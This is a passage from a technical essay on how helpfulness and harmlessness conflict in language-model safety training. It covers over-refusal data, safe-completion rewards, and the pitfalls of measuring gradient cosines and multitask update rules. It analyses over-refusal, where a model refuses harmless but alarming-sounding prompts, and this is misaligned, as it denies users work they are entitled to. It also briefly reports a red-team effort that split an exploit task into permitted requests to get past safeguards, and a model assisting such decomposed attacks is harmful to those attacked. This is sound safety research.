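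Fable 5's over-refusal rate of 0.01% on the API therefore describes the model rather than the product. Most users whose question triggers the classifiers still get an answer, but it comes from Opus 4.8 and is lower in quality. A test that counts only refusals would miss this loss.

OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that they can also hinder benign users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Anthropic later reported that Fable 5.1's classifiers block significantly less defensive programming work than Fable 5's did, though still more than Opus 5's. It chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. As long as developers widen safety margins for more capable models, a stronger model can come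 with more refusals even if its own judgement has improved.

### What the first harmlessness data left out

Over-refusal was already a problem for Bai and colleagues in 2022. Many of their early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. To find out why, the researchers compared the reward-model scores of the policy's replies with those of the responses in their comparison data. The policy's replies scored near the top of the range on harmlessness prompts but only in the ordinary range on helpfulness prompts, with plenty of room to improve. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

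One reason is that refusing is easy to learn. A model can get a very good harmlessness score by recognising harmful requests and replying "I can't answer that" to all of them. Helpfulness is harder to learn because every request needs its own answer.

The way the researchers collected harmlessness data made the problem worse. Crowdworkers had to pick the more harmful of two replies so that the team could explore how badly the models might behave. This lost no information about any pair, but it changed which pairs came up. Conversations got worse from turn to turn, whereas those in the helpfulness data improved. After the first turn, workers were mostly comparing replies in exchanges that had already gone wrong, and the data rarely included an excellent reply to a dangerous request.

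Bai and colleagues used the term "hostage negotiation" for replies in which the assistant explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. Such a reply would be at least as harmless as a flat refusal and more helpful, so a policy that only refuses flatly is below the Pareto frontier. But a reward model that has seen few such replies can't reliably score them above "I can't answer that", so RLHF does little to train the policy to write them.

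As a partial remedy, the researchers used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during RLHF. This changes the balance between the two objectives but can't teach the policy a better way to decline. They also planned to have workers choose the best reply instead of the worst. But the workers were still supposed to provoke harmful behaviour, and in early trials some found it confusing to do so while picking the least harmful reply, which often led to labelling errors.

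These gaps matter for other measurements too, since researchers still use HH-RLHF to study the conflict, as Tanwar and Atanasova did in 2026. In the dataset's harmlessness data, a bare refusal is close to the best reply available. Some of the conflict that researchers find between helpfulness and harmlessness will therefore come from how Anthropic collected the data, and a dataset with better refusals should show less conflict.

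### How much safety data is too much?

If safety data teach a model to refuse, adding more might increase over-refusal. Meta tested this for *Llama 2* by keeping the helpfulness data fixed and varying the safety data from none to the full set of about 100,000 examples. As the safety data grew, average safety scores rose and average helpfulness scores hardly changed. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts. But on a small set of borderline prompts, which were harmless but sounded alarming, the false refusal rate rose as Meta added safety data, reaching 27%.

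Average helpfulness is a poor measure of over-refusal. Borderline prompts are so rare among ordinary requests that a model can refuse a quarter of them without visibly changing its overall score.

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023) found that just a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training set, made models substantially safer without significantly reducing their scores on standard benchmarks. With too many safety examples, the models began to refuse safe prompts that looked like unsafe ones.

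Both experiments fit the two-weight policy described earlier, in which $g$ was a general readiness to comply and $c$ was the weight on a danger detector. Safety examples that contain only dangerous prompts lower $g$ as well as raising $c$. Once the policy reliably refuses those prompts, adding more like them will do little for safety and may still lower its readiness to comply with similar requests. The data also need harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, paired with proper answers. If the training data include both a question about killing a process and one about killing a neighbour, the word "kill" no longer predicts the label, and the model has to rely on something else in the request. The number of safety examples then matters less than whether the data include these harmless counterparts.

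### Rewarding the most helpful safe reply

Better prompts help a model decide whether to refuse. Another approach allows responses other than full compliance or refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method OpenAI used to do this in GPT-5.

Safe-completion training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example replies and learns to reason over the text of OpenAI's safety policies. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model based on its reply, not on a guess about the user's intent. Replies lose reward in proportion to how seriously they violate the policy. Those that comply earn reward for helping the user, either directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative.

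A simplified version of such a reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. We can see its effect by scoring three possible replies to a request for dangerous instructions, first with this product and then with a fixed weighted sum that gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
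| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Refusal with reasons and a safe alternative | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The weighted sum gives the dangerous instructions the higher reward, because enough helpfulness can offset any amount of harm. A larger weight on safety would correct this, but it would also shrink the reward for improving a reply that is already safe. Multiplying the two scores gives any reply with a safety score of 0 a reward of 0, however helpful it is, and ranks safe replies by helpfulness alone. The policy therefore gets a much higher reward for a constructive refusal than for a bare one, a distinction that models could hardly learn from HH-RLHF.

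The method should also make mistakes less harmful. If a model can only comply or refuse, misjudging whether the shopkeeper is really a thief means it either helps a thief fully or refuses to help a real shopkeeper. A model that can also give partial replies can describe common shoplifting methods in enough detail for someone to spot them, while leaving out advice on avoiding detection. That reply is fairly useful and not very dangerous, whoever is asking.

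OpenAI's results support the same conclusion. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* reports that GPT-5 was safer than the earlier model o3 on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. GPT-5's remaining failures were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so this comparison can't isolate the method's effect, but OpenAI's controlled experiments also favoured safe completions.

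Some researchers pursue the same goal without retraining. *ALTSTEER* (2026) changes a model's behaviour while it is running. It leaves the decision to refuse alone and is meant to make refusals explain themselves and offer something constructive. HH-RLHF had merged the questions of when to refuse and what a refusal should contain, and this method separates them. Improving the content of refusals does not reduce safety as long as the added material is harmless.

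Better replies can also reduce label conflict. When annotators compare full instructions for something dangerous with a bare refusal, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels will usually disagree. When they compare a bare refusal with a constructive one, the constructive refusal should win on helpfulness and at least tie on harmlessness, even if the prompt is just as dangerous. The measured rate of label conflict therefore depends on the sampled responses as well as the prompts.

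### Where good data leave a conflict

For some requests, the dangerous detail is what the user needs. A security engineer who wants to prove that a flaw is serious may need a working exploit rather than a general description. Any reply that meets that need would also help an attacker who sent the same words.

Developers can resolve this with information about the user, but not with more training on the text of requests. Anthropic sells one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for Mythos. OpenAI instead trained GPT-6 Astra to be able to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests, and it applies this stricter boundary to users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Both policies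 reduce the conflict by treating identical requests differently depending on who sends them. However, they still restrict legitimate users who can't get approval or whom OpenAI has flagged by mistake.

Other requests are harmless individually but add up to a forbidden task. The security firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic found that in ten of them, the testers had split the task into defensive or educational requests that its policy allows, such as fixing a flaw or explaining a class of vulnerabilities, without revealing the overall goal to Fable 5.1. Four of those ten sessions ended with a working exploit, but each time a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. The safeguards did block requests that stated the goal. Refusing the split-up requests too would have meant refusing questions that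 defenders ask every day.

People disagree about which replies are harmful. Safe-completion training rewards a model for declining the dangerous part of a request and helping with the rest. Fable 5.1 did roughly this when it refused to name a dose and then explained how to inject more safely. Many health workers would call that advice harm reduction, but Anthropic's graders marked many such replies as failures because of the procedural detail. More preference pairs won't resolve the disagreement until someone decides how to label them, and the size of the conflict measured by a benchmark will depend on that decision.

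## How is gradient conflict measured, and what can mislead the measurement?

Gradients show conflict during training more directly than refusal rates, which describe only the finished model. Researchers compute the gradients of the helpfulness and harmlessness objectives at the same weights and compare their directions, usually with the gradient cosine, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It takes one line of code to compute but is hard to interpret in a network with millions of weights.

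### From one training step to a cosine

Suppose objectives A and B have losses $L_A$ and $L_B$ with gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$. A training step of size $\eta$ for A changes each weight $k$ by $-\eta\, g_{A,k}$, which alters $L_B$ by about $g_{B,k}$ times that amount. Adding up over all the weights gives the inner-product rule behind the definition of gradient conflict:

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta \sum_k g_{A,k}\, g_{B,k} = -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B = -\eta\, |g_A|\,|g_B| \cos\varphi$$

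where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. The gradient cosine is therefore

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{|g_A|\,|g_B|}$$

The step for A has length $\eta|g_A|$. A small step of that length can lower B's loss by at most $\eta|g_A||g_B|$. The cosine is the fraction of this maximum reduction that the step for A achieves. If the cosine is −0.5, the step raises B's loss by half as much as a step of the same length for B would lower it.

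This holds only at the current weights and only for small steps. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a single weight $\theta$ and the losses $(\theta-10)^2$ and $\theta^2$. At $\theta=-20$, increasing $\theta$ lowers both losses, so the cosine is 1. At $\theta=5$, increasing it lowers the first loss but raises the second, so the cosine is −1. From $\theta=-20$, a gradient step on the first loss with learning rate $\eta=0.01$ lowers the second from 400 to about 376, close to the predicted fall of 24. With $\eta=1$, the step overshoots to $\theta=40$ and the second loss rises to 1,600, even though the cosine was 1 at the starting point.

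### When a joint step harms one objective

When developers train on both objectives at once, each step follows the sum of the gradients. As with the two-weight policy, this can improve both objectives despite a negative cosine. For example, $g_1=(1,\,0)$ and $g_2=(-0.5,\,0.87)$ have length 1 and a cosine of −0.5. Their sum is $(0.5,\,0.87)$, which has an inner product of 0.5 with each gradient, so each loss falls half as fast as it would if the step followed that loss's gradient alone.

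Now make the second gradient four times longer, with the angle unchanged. The sum becomes $(-1,\,3.46)$. Its inner product with $g_1$ is −1, so the first loss rises, while the second falls 14 times as fast as the first rises. In general, the sum harms objective 1 when

$$|g_2| \times (-\cos\varphi) > |g_1|$$

With a cosine of −0.5, the second gradient has to be more than twice as long as the first, and with a cosine of −0.05, more than 20 times as long. Scalarisation multiplies the length of each objective's gradient by that objective's weight, which is why a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness could initially make the two-weight policy more willing to explain the bomb, although equal weights did not.

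Some papers count a conflict when the tasks' combined gradient opposes the gradient of one task. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) uses the average gradient for this test, and *PiKE* (2025), which reports that such conflicts are rare in large-scale language model training, uses the total gradient. This test is stricter than checking for a negative cosine between two tasks' gradients, so two papers could count different numbers of conflicts in the same training run.

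Measuring gradient conflict requires the lengths of the two gradients as well as the cosine between them, and the lengths may matter more. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, compared gradients in image models that learned several tasks at once. In every setup, gradient lengths differed more between tasks than between images on the same task, but this was not consistently true of gradient directions.

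### Why a cosine near zero is hard to read

In a space with many dimensions, almost any two directions are close to perpendicular. The cosine between random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. *Debiased Orthogonal Boundary-Driven Efficient Noise Mitigation* (2024) uses this result in its proofs. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) measured gradients over about 84 million weights using LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. For that many weights, the standard deviation is about 0.0001.

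This standard assumes that gradients spread evenly over all the dimensions, but real gradients don't. By this standard, a cosine of −0.005 is far too large to be chance. If gradients effectively varied in only 10,000 directions, however, chance alone would produce cosines of about 0.01 in magnitude, and −0.005 would be unremarkable. The chance level calculated from the number of weights is therefore a minimum, and the true level may be much higher.

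Noise is a bigger problem. Researchers estimate a gradient from a batch, a small sample of the training data, so each measured gradient is the true one plus a random error. The errors in two independent batches have no tendency to line up, so they leave the inner product unchanged on average. For this reason Du and colleagues argue that noise won't affect the cosine. However, errors do make both gradients longer, and the cosine divides by their lengths. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, derive the size of this effect for a single noisy gradient. Applied to two noisy gradients from batches of $n$ examples, their approximation gives

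$$\cos_{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{\cos_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{(1+\nu_A/n)(1+\nu_B/n)}}$$

where each noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient for a single example divided by the squared length of the true gradient.

A small batch can make a strong conflict look like no relationship. Suppose, for illustration, that the true gradient accounts for 1% of the squared length of each measured gradient, and noise accounts for the rest. The noise then shrinks a true cosine of −0.5 by a factor of 100, to −0.005. If these measurements came from batches of 32 examples, using batches of about 3,200 would raise the true gradient's share of the squared length to half and change the measured cosine to −0.25.

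Measured cosines can be very noisy. *GradAlign* (2026), which chooses reinforcement-learning problems using the cosines between their gradients and those of a validation set, computed these cosines twice with freshly sampled responses. The two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512.

Du and colleagues trained a simulated agent to navigate a grid using its own reward and a teacher's advice, and dropped the teacher's gradient whenever its cosine with the reward gradient was negative. When the teacher was perfect, this rule did worse than adding the two gradients. They attributed this to the same kind of noise. Any method that acts on the sign of a measured cosine, such as conflict projection, runs the same risk.

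Rounding can also destroy a gradient's direction. Developers usually fine-tune language models in bf16, a 16-bit number format. Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, computed the same gradients in bf16 and in the more precise fp32 for Google's Gemma-4 models. On prompts of 2,000 tokens or more, the cosine between the two versions was at least 0.96 in the upper third of the network but close to zero in the lower third. A cosine between a bf16 gradient from those lower layers and any other gradient would therefore mean little. The problem was milder on short text prompts and in Qwen3.8-27B. Bhandari and colleagues used bf16 with sequences of up to 1,024 tokens on a Llama model, which may not have the same problem. Recomputing a few of their gradients in fp32 would show whether it does.

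### Looking only at the weights that changed most

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied how ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training. They compared each example's gradient with the direction from the aligned model's weights back to the pretrained model's weights. Over all parameters, the cosines were close to zero, at about 0.006, even where an example's cosine had a statistically significant correlation with the length of its gradient.

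One remedy, TopK-Cosine, computes the cosine over only the 1,000 weights that alignment training had changed most within a chosen part of the network. In one matrix in the last layer of a small Qwen2.5 model, this raised the average cosine from 0.029 to 0.119 for examples with the longest gradients, and from 0.027 to 0.104 for examples with medium-length gradients.

TopK-Cosine's larger values are easier to read but don't carry more information. The correlation with gradient length was 0.50 for the ordinary cosine and 0.41 for TopK-Cosine. Using only 1,000 weights also raises the chance level to at least $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03, so a cosine four times as large isn't evidence four times as strong. A training step changes the loss through all the weights, including the ones TopK-Cosine ignores. TopK-Cosine could therefore help researchers locate a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness,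 but it couldn't help them determine whether a step for one objective harms the other overall.

The sign of these results is also a problem. Training moves against the gradient, so with the gradient and direction as Bach and colleagues define them, a positive cosine means that a training step moves the model away from its pretrained weights. They take a positive cosine as a hint of the opposite, that an example pushes the model back towards its pretrained state.

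### Controls for a sound measurement

The first baseline for a cosine between two objectives is the cosine between two separate batches of the same objective. In the illustration above, two batches of helpfulness data would have a cosine of only 0.01, because 99% of each gradient's squared length is noise. Dividing the measured −0.005 by 0.01 recovers the true cosine of −0.5. If the objectives have different noise levels, the divisor is the square root of the product of their same-objective cosines.

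The batches must not share examples. Averaging a few gradients and measuring the length of the result overstates the signal because, as *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) points out, the average still contains noise. With ten batches and a true signal of 1%, this method would give about 11%.

The cosine between gradients from the same objective can also be surprisingly high. *LESSER* (2026), which selects fine-tuning examples by their gradients, reports a median cosine of 0.81 between two random batches of 128 examples. Gradients in supervised fine-tuning mostly share one direction, regardless of the examples' topic. *LESSER* subtracts this common direction before comparing datasets. That suits its purpose, but a study of conflict also needs the original cosine, because the shared part of a gradient changes the loss too.

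The right reference value depends on the type of training. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that the shared direction remains in supervised fine-tuning but cancels in reinforcement learning, where the weights on a group of responses sum to zero. DPO subtracts the rejected response's gradient from the preferred one's, which should also cancel much of the shared direction. A cosine of 0.1 between two objectives could therefore be low for supervised fine-tuning and high for DPO.

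Researchers also need to test their method on two objectives that are known to help each other. Bhandari and colleagues happened to include such a pair, instruction following and honesty, from the UltraFeedback dataset. They trained a model with DPO on one objective and then on the other, and compared gradients during the second stage. Training on honesty nearly doubled the model's average preference margin for instruction following, from 8.2 to 15.1, yet the average gradient cosine was only 0.004. In the reverse order, the honesty margin rose from 5.3 to 13.1 with an average cosine of −0.001.

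A measurement that fails to detect such a large benefit could also fail to detect an equally large harm. The UltraFeedback result therefore considerably weakens an inference by Bhandari and colleagues, who also found cosines near zero for helpfulness and harmlessness and took them as a sign that the gradients don't directly oppose each other. They also measured only five to eight steps per run, each time against a single fixed batch for the earlier objective, and did not report how similar two batches of the same objective were.

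Averaging over prompts or layers can hide a conflict. Suppose the harmlessness gradient has an inner product of +2 with the helpfulness gradient on ordinary requests and −2 with the helpfulness gradient on requests that sound alarming. If the helpfulness data contain equal numbers of both kinds of request, the overall inner product is zero. Layers with large gradients can also dominate the overall cosine. If two gradients each have length 10 and their cosine is 0.1 in one layer, and each have length 1 and their cosine is −0.9 in another, their cosine over both layers is +0.09.

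Researchers can measure the gradient cosine separately for each layer with little extra work. *Select or Project?* (2026) shows that storing the inner products for each part of the network is enough to reconstruct the cosine for any combination of parts. Measuring only a few layers can mislead, because the others may not agree with them. *LESSER* ranked examples by their gradient cosine with a target task, and the ranking from the output layer alone had a median correlation of 0.52 with the ranking from the whole network. Adding half of the remaining layers raised the correlation only to 0.65.

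The cosine between raw gradients can also mislead because most developers use an optimiser from the Adam family, which rescales the gradient before updating the weights. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by that weight's typical gradient size. Suppose objective A's gradient is $(10,\,1)$ and B's is $(1,\,-5)$. Their inner product is +5, so a plain gradient step for A helps B. Adam's first step rescales both components of A's gradient to 1, and the inner product of $(1,\,1)$ with B's gradient is −4, so the actual update harms B even though the gradient cosine is positive. Wei and colleagues note that their analysis of cosines applies less directly to training with AdamW, a common version of Adam.

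The running average also reduces noise. *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later* (2026) finds that with Muon, another optimiser, the direction of the averaged gradient stayed much closer to the true signal than that of a single batch's gradient as batches shrank. With that paper's decay rate of 0.95 and a constant signal, averaging would raise the signal's share in the illustration from 1% to about 28%. The inner product between the optimiser's actual update for one objective and the gradient of the other is therefore less noisy and more relevant than the raw gradient cosine.

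Finally, researchers need to add up the effects over many steps, because the errors in different batches partly cancel while a consistent signal accumulates. In the illustration, if the true gradients stayed the same, the two objectives' summed movements over 100 steps would have a cosine of about −0.25, compared with −0.005 for single steps. In practice the true gradients change, so researchers should also train on one objective and track the other's loss.

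Lee's experiments show why this last check matters. Blocking one unstable path in Gemma-4's backward pass produced a gradient that matched the accurate one poorly at a single step, with a cosine between 0.01 and 0.35. Training with it still reached a lower average validation loss than training with the accurate gradient (0.296 against 0.336).

Cosines can still predict the results of training, especially for ranking options. *LESSER* sorted training examples by gradient similarity to a target task, divided them into ten groups and trained a separate model on 500 examples from each. When similarity was measured with LESS, an older method based on LoRA gradients, the groups' similarity ranks had an average correlation of 0.89 with the models' loss ranks on the target task, with more similar groups giving lower losses. Noise that shrinks all the cosines equally doesn't change their ranking,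 but it would undermine a claim that two objectives are unrelated because their cosine is near zero.

### Opposition inside a single preference loss

Training on a single objective can go wrong in a way that looks like conflict between two objectives. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) calls this gradient entanglement. It involves the two responses within one preference pair. DPO widens the gap between their log-probabilities without specifying which one should change.

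Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. After a small DPO step, the log-probabilities change by about

$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\left(|g_w|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\left(g_w \cdot g_l - |g_l|^2\right)$$

where $C$ is a positive number. The gap between them never shrinks. But if $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and their cosine is 0.8, the inner product is 1.6. The preferred response's log-probability then falls by $0.6C$ and the rejected one's by $2.4C$. With the lengths swapped, both rise, and an unsafe response becomes more likely even though the loss has improved.

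This problem comes from a strongly positive inner product between the two responses' gradients, whereas gradient conflict means a negative one. The inner product can be strongly positive because the two responses often share most of their words. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model, to label the sentiment of short texts. When the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", their gradients had a negative cosine and the preferred response became more likely, as intended. When both responses continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the cosine was positive and the preferred response became less likely. Its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. In larger models trained to summarise posts, DPO also lowered the probability of both responses.

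Entanglement can therefore be mistaken for a conflict between objectives. If good answers become less likely after DPO on harmlessness data, the two objectives may conflict, or the loss may have lowered the probabilities of two similar responses together. Training on helpfulness pairs alone would help distinguish these explanations, since the harmlessness objective could not cause any drop in the probability of the preferred answers in that case.

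## When does gradient conflict harm multitask learning?

Researchers studied gradient conflict in multitask learning before anyone applied the idea to safety training. In multitask learning, one network learns several tasks at once, such as labelling the objects in a street scene and estimating how far away they are. It sometimes does worse on each task than separate networks would. Several groups blamed conflicting gradients and designed training methods to counteract them. In 2022, two large comparisons found that minimizing a simple weighted sum of the losses worked just as well as these methods.

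### Three conditions for harm

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, which defined conflict as a negative cosine between gradients, attributes the harm to a "tragic triad" of conflict, gradients of very different lengths, and high curvature, where the gradient changes quickly as the weights move. The task with the longer gradient dominates the sum, and high curvature means that each step helps that task less, and hurts the other more, than the gradients predict. The paper doesn't treat conflict alone as harmful, because following the sum of the gradients is still the right way to lower the summed loss.

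The paper's remedy is conflict projection, or PCGrad. When two gradients have a negative inner product, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{|g_2|^2}\, g_2, \qquad g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{|g_1|^2}\, g_1$$

It then adds the two results. If the inner product is zero or positive, it leaves the gradients alone.

The earlier pair of gradients, $g_1 = (1,\,0)$ and $g_2 = (-2,\,3.46)$, has a cosine of −0.5 and lengths 1 and 4. An update using their plain sum raised the first loss. Their inner product is −2, so projection gives $g_1' = (0.75,\,0.43)$ and $g_2' = (0,\,3.46)$, which add up to $(0.75,\,3.90)$. This update has an inner product of 0.75 with $g_1$ and 12 with $g_2$, so a small step now lowers both losses.

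The second loss still falls 16 times as fast as the first. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, proves that this imbalance grows with the square of the ratio between the gradients' lengths. It corrects the imbalance by scaling the projected gradients to equal length before adding them. For the example pair, the update then has a cosine of 0.5 with each gradient.

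*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* proves two results about PCGrad with two tasks. The first is that if the losses are convex (bowl-shaped) and the steps are small, PCGrad ends either at the minimum of the summed loss or at a point where the gradients are exactly opposite. The second gives conditions under which a PCGrad step leaves the summed loss no higher than an ordinary step would. These conditions correspond to the triad, but they are demanding. If the cosine between the gradients is −0.5, one gradient must be about seven times as long as the other. The step must also be at least twice the largest size that the first result allows, and an ordinary step that large overshoots and doesn't lower the summed loss. The proof therefore shows an advantage over ordinary training only when the learning rate is too high, which developers could also fix by lowering the rate, though PCGrad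 may help in other conditions too.

The paper's experiments looked more impressive. On Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, a policy trained with PCGrad learned all the tasks in a set of 10 and about 70% of those in a set of 50. A policy with standard training learned fewer than half the tasks in either set.

### Three other update rules

Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted an older method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), to deep networks. MGDA considers every weighted average of the gradients and follows the shortest one. With two tasks, the update is

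$$d = \alpha g_1 + (1-\alpha) g_2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{(g_2 - g_1)\cdot g_2}{|g_1 - g_2|^2}$$

with $\alpha$ limited to the range from 0 to 1. Either $d$ is zero, and no small step helps every task, or a small enough step against $d$ improves them all. In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.86 and both losses fall at the same rate. MGDA favours the task with the smaller gradient, and *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding--Generation Trade-off?* (2026) points out that lengthening such an update doesn't correct its direction.

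Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Vaccine*, studied translation models, in which each pair of languages is a task. Many of their tasks had positive cosines, so PCGrad rarely changed anything. Their method, GradVac, keeps a running average $\hat\phi$ of the cosine between each pair of tasks. If the current cosine $\phi$ is below that average, GradVac adds enough of $g_2$ to $g_1$ to restore it:

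$$g_1' = g_1 + \frac{|g_1|\left(\hat\phi\sqrt{1-\phi^2} - \phi\sqrt{1-\hat\phi^2}\right)}{|g_2|\sqrt{1-\hat\phi^2}}\, g_2$$

If two gradients of equal length usually have a cosine of 0.5 but now have a cosine of 0.2, GradVac adds 0.37 times $g_2$ to $g_1$ to bring the cosine back to its target of 0.5. If the target is zero, the formula reduces to PCGrad's. For two convex losses whose gradients have a positive cosine, Wang and colleagues prove that GradVac reaches the minimum of the summed loss if the steps are small enough.

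They also trained English-to-French translation alongside one other language and found that French translation scores were higher when the two tasks' gradients were more similar. Conflict may not explain this, however, since similar languages share vocabulary and grammar that can help a model learn both.

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* introduced CAGrad, which looks for an update near the average gradient $g_0$ that does the most for whichever task gains least:

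$$\max_d \min_i\; g_i \cdot d \quad \text{subject to} \quad |d - g_0| \le c\,|g_0|$$

Setting $c=0$ in CAGrad gives ordinary gradient descent, and very large values give MGDA's direction. For $c$ below 1, with smooth losses and small steps, CAGrad converges to a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero. Individual steps may still not help both tasks, and in the example the first loss still rises with $c=0.2$.

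The table compares the rules on the example pair. The middle columns show how much each loss falls per unit of distance moved in a small step. Every update here is a weighted sum of the two original gradients, which explains the last column.

| Update rule | Fall in loss 1 | Fall in loss 2 | Weight on task 1 for each unit on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −0.28 (a rise) | 3.88 | 1.0 |
| PCGrad | 0.19 | 3.02 | 2.7 |
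| CAGrad, $c=0.5$ | 0.23 | 2.92 | 2.8 |
| PCGrad with equal lengths | 0.50 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| MGDA | 0.76 | 0.76 | 6.0 |

These figures hold for plain gradient steps. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) tests whether conflict-free directions survive the optimiser's changes to the update.

### Why a stopping point can be a poor one

MGDA stops wherever no small step improves both tasks, and with two tasks, PCGrad stops wherever their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Every Pareto-optimal model is at such a Pareto-critical point, but as Sener and Koltun acknowledge, a Pareto-critical point may not be Pareto optimal. For example, the model could be stuck in a poor local minimum of both tasks' losses while a much better solution exists elsewhere.

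A point can also be Pareto optimal and still be a bad compromise. Take the losses $(\theta-10)^2$ and $\theta^2$ again. Between 0 and 10 the two gradients are opposite, so every point there is Pareto critical and, in this case, Pareto optimal. If PCGrad starts at $\theta=-20$ with small steps, it moves right until it has just passed 0, where the projected gradients vanish. The losses there are close to 100 and 0. If it starts at 30, it stops just below 10, where the losses are close to 0 and 100. Ordinary gradient descent on the sum reaches $\theta=5$ from either starting point, and both losses there are 25.

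The same could happen to an assistant. If a policy refuses everything so reliably that its harmlessness gradient is zero, MGDA puts all the weight on that gradient and stops, however unhelpful the policy is. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* argues that noise from small batches makes exactly opposite gradients unlikely in practice. Noise can keep training moving, but it provides no basis for choosing between compromises. It also biases the weights that MGDA calculates, as *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (2023) notes.

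### Do well-tuned weighted sums match these methods?

Each update in these methods is a weighted sum of gradients, so they differ from scalarisation only in changing the weights during training. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) examines whether changing the weights works better than the simplest alternative, adding the losses with equal weights.

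They compared the plain sum with MGDA, PCGrad and several other methods on three image benchmarks and on Meta-World. They gave the plain sum standard protections against overfitting, such as randomly switching off neurons, penalising large weights and choosing the best checkpoint on validation data. No specialised method consistently beat the plain sum. On CelebA, a set of face images with 40 attributes to predict, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the data. On the 50 Meta-World tasks, a run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and MGDA needed more than a week. PCGrad's average success rate on those tasks was slightly higher than the plain sum's, but not significantly so.

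Much of PCGrad's original advantage on Meta-World may have come from a weak baseline. Kurin and colleagues attribute the low earlier scores for ordinary training, which sums the task losses, to unnormalised rewards, which let tasks with large rewards dominate. After they stabilised training with standard techniques, ordinary training matched PCGrad on the 10-task set.

They also suggest why the specialised methods had seemed to help. Without protection against overfitting on CelebA, the plain sum and most of the specialised methods quickly drove the training losses close to their minimum, so conflict was not preventing the network from learning the tasks. The specialised methods mainly delayed overfitting, and a penalty on large weights did the same.

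Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested fixed but unequal weights. They trained small models to translate from English into both French and Chinese, expecting two such different languages to interfere strongly. They tried nine shares of French data, from 10% to 90%, with six learning rates each, for a total of 54 models. The best of these formed a frontier of trade-offs between the two tasks. PCGrad, MGDA and three other methods all matched that frontier but did not improve on it. In most runs, the task weights set by PCGrad, MGDA and two of the others hardly changed during training, so these methods were in effect using a fixed weighting.

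Replacing Chinese with German gave a similar result. With Romanian, which had 610,000 training examples against French's 41 million, the trade-off disappeared on test data. One fixed mixture, near 30:70, was best for both languages, while the specialised methods ended up near equal weights and did significantly worse. The two tasks still traded off on training loss, so a conflict during training does not always lead to a trade-off on new data.

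Computing a separate gradient for each task also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. Xin and colleagues found that a network four times as deep, trained in the ordinary way, ran at a similar speed and did better on both languages. But the sweep of 54 models also takes a lot of compute, which they describe as prohibitive.

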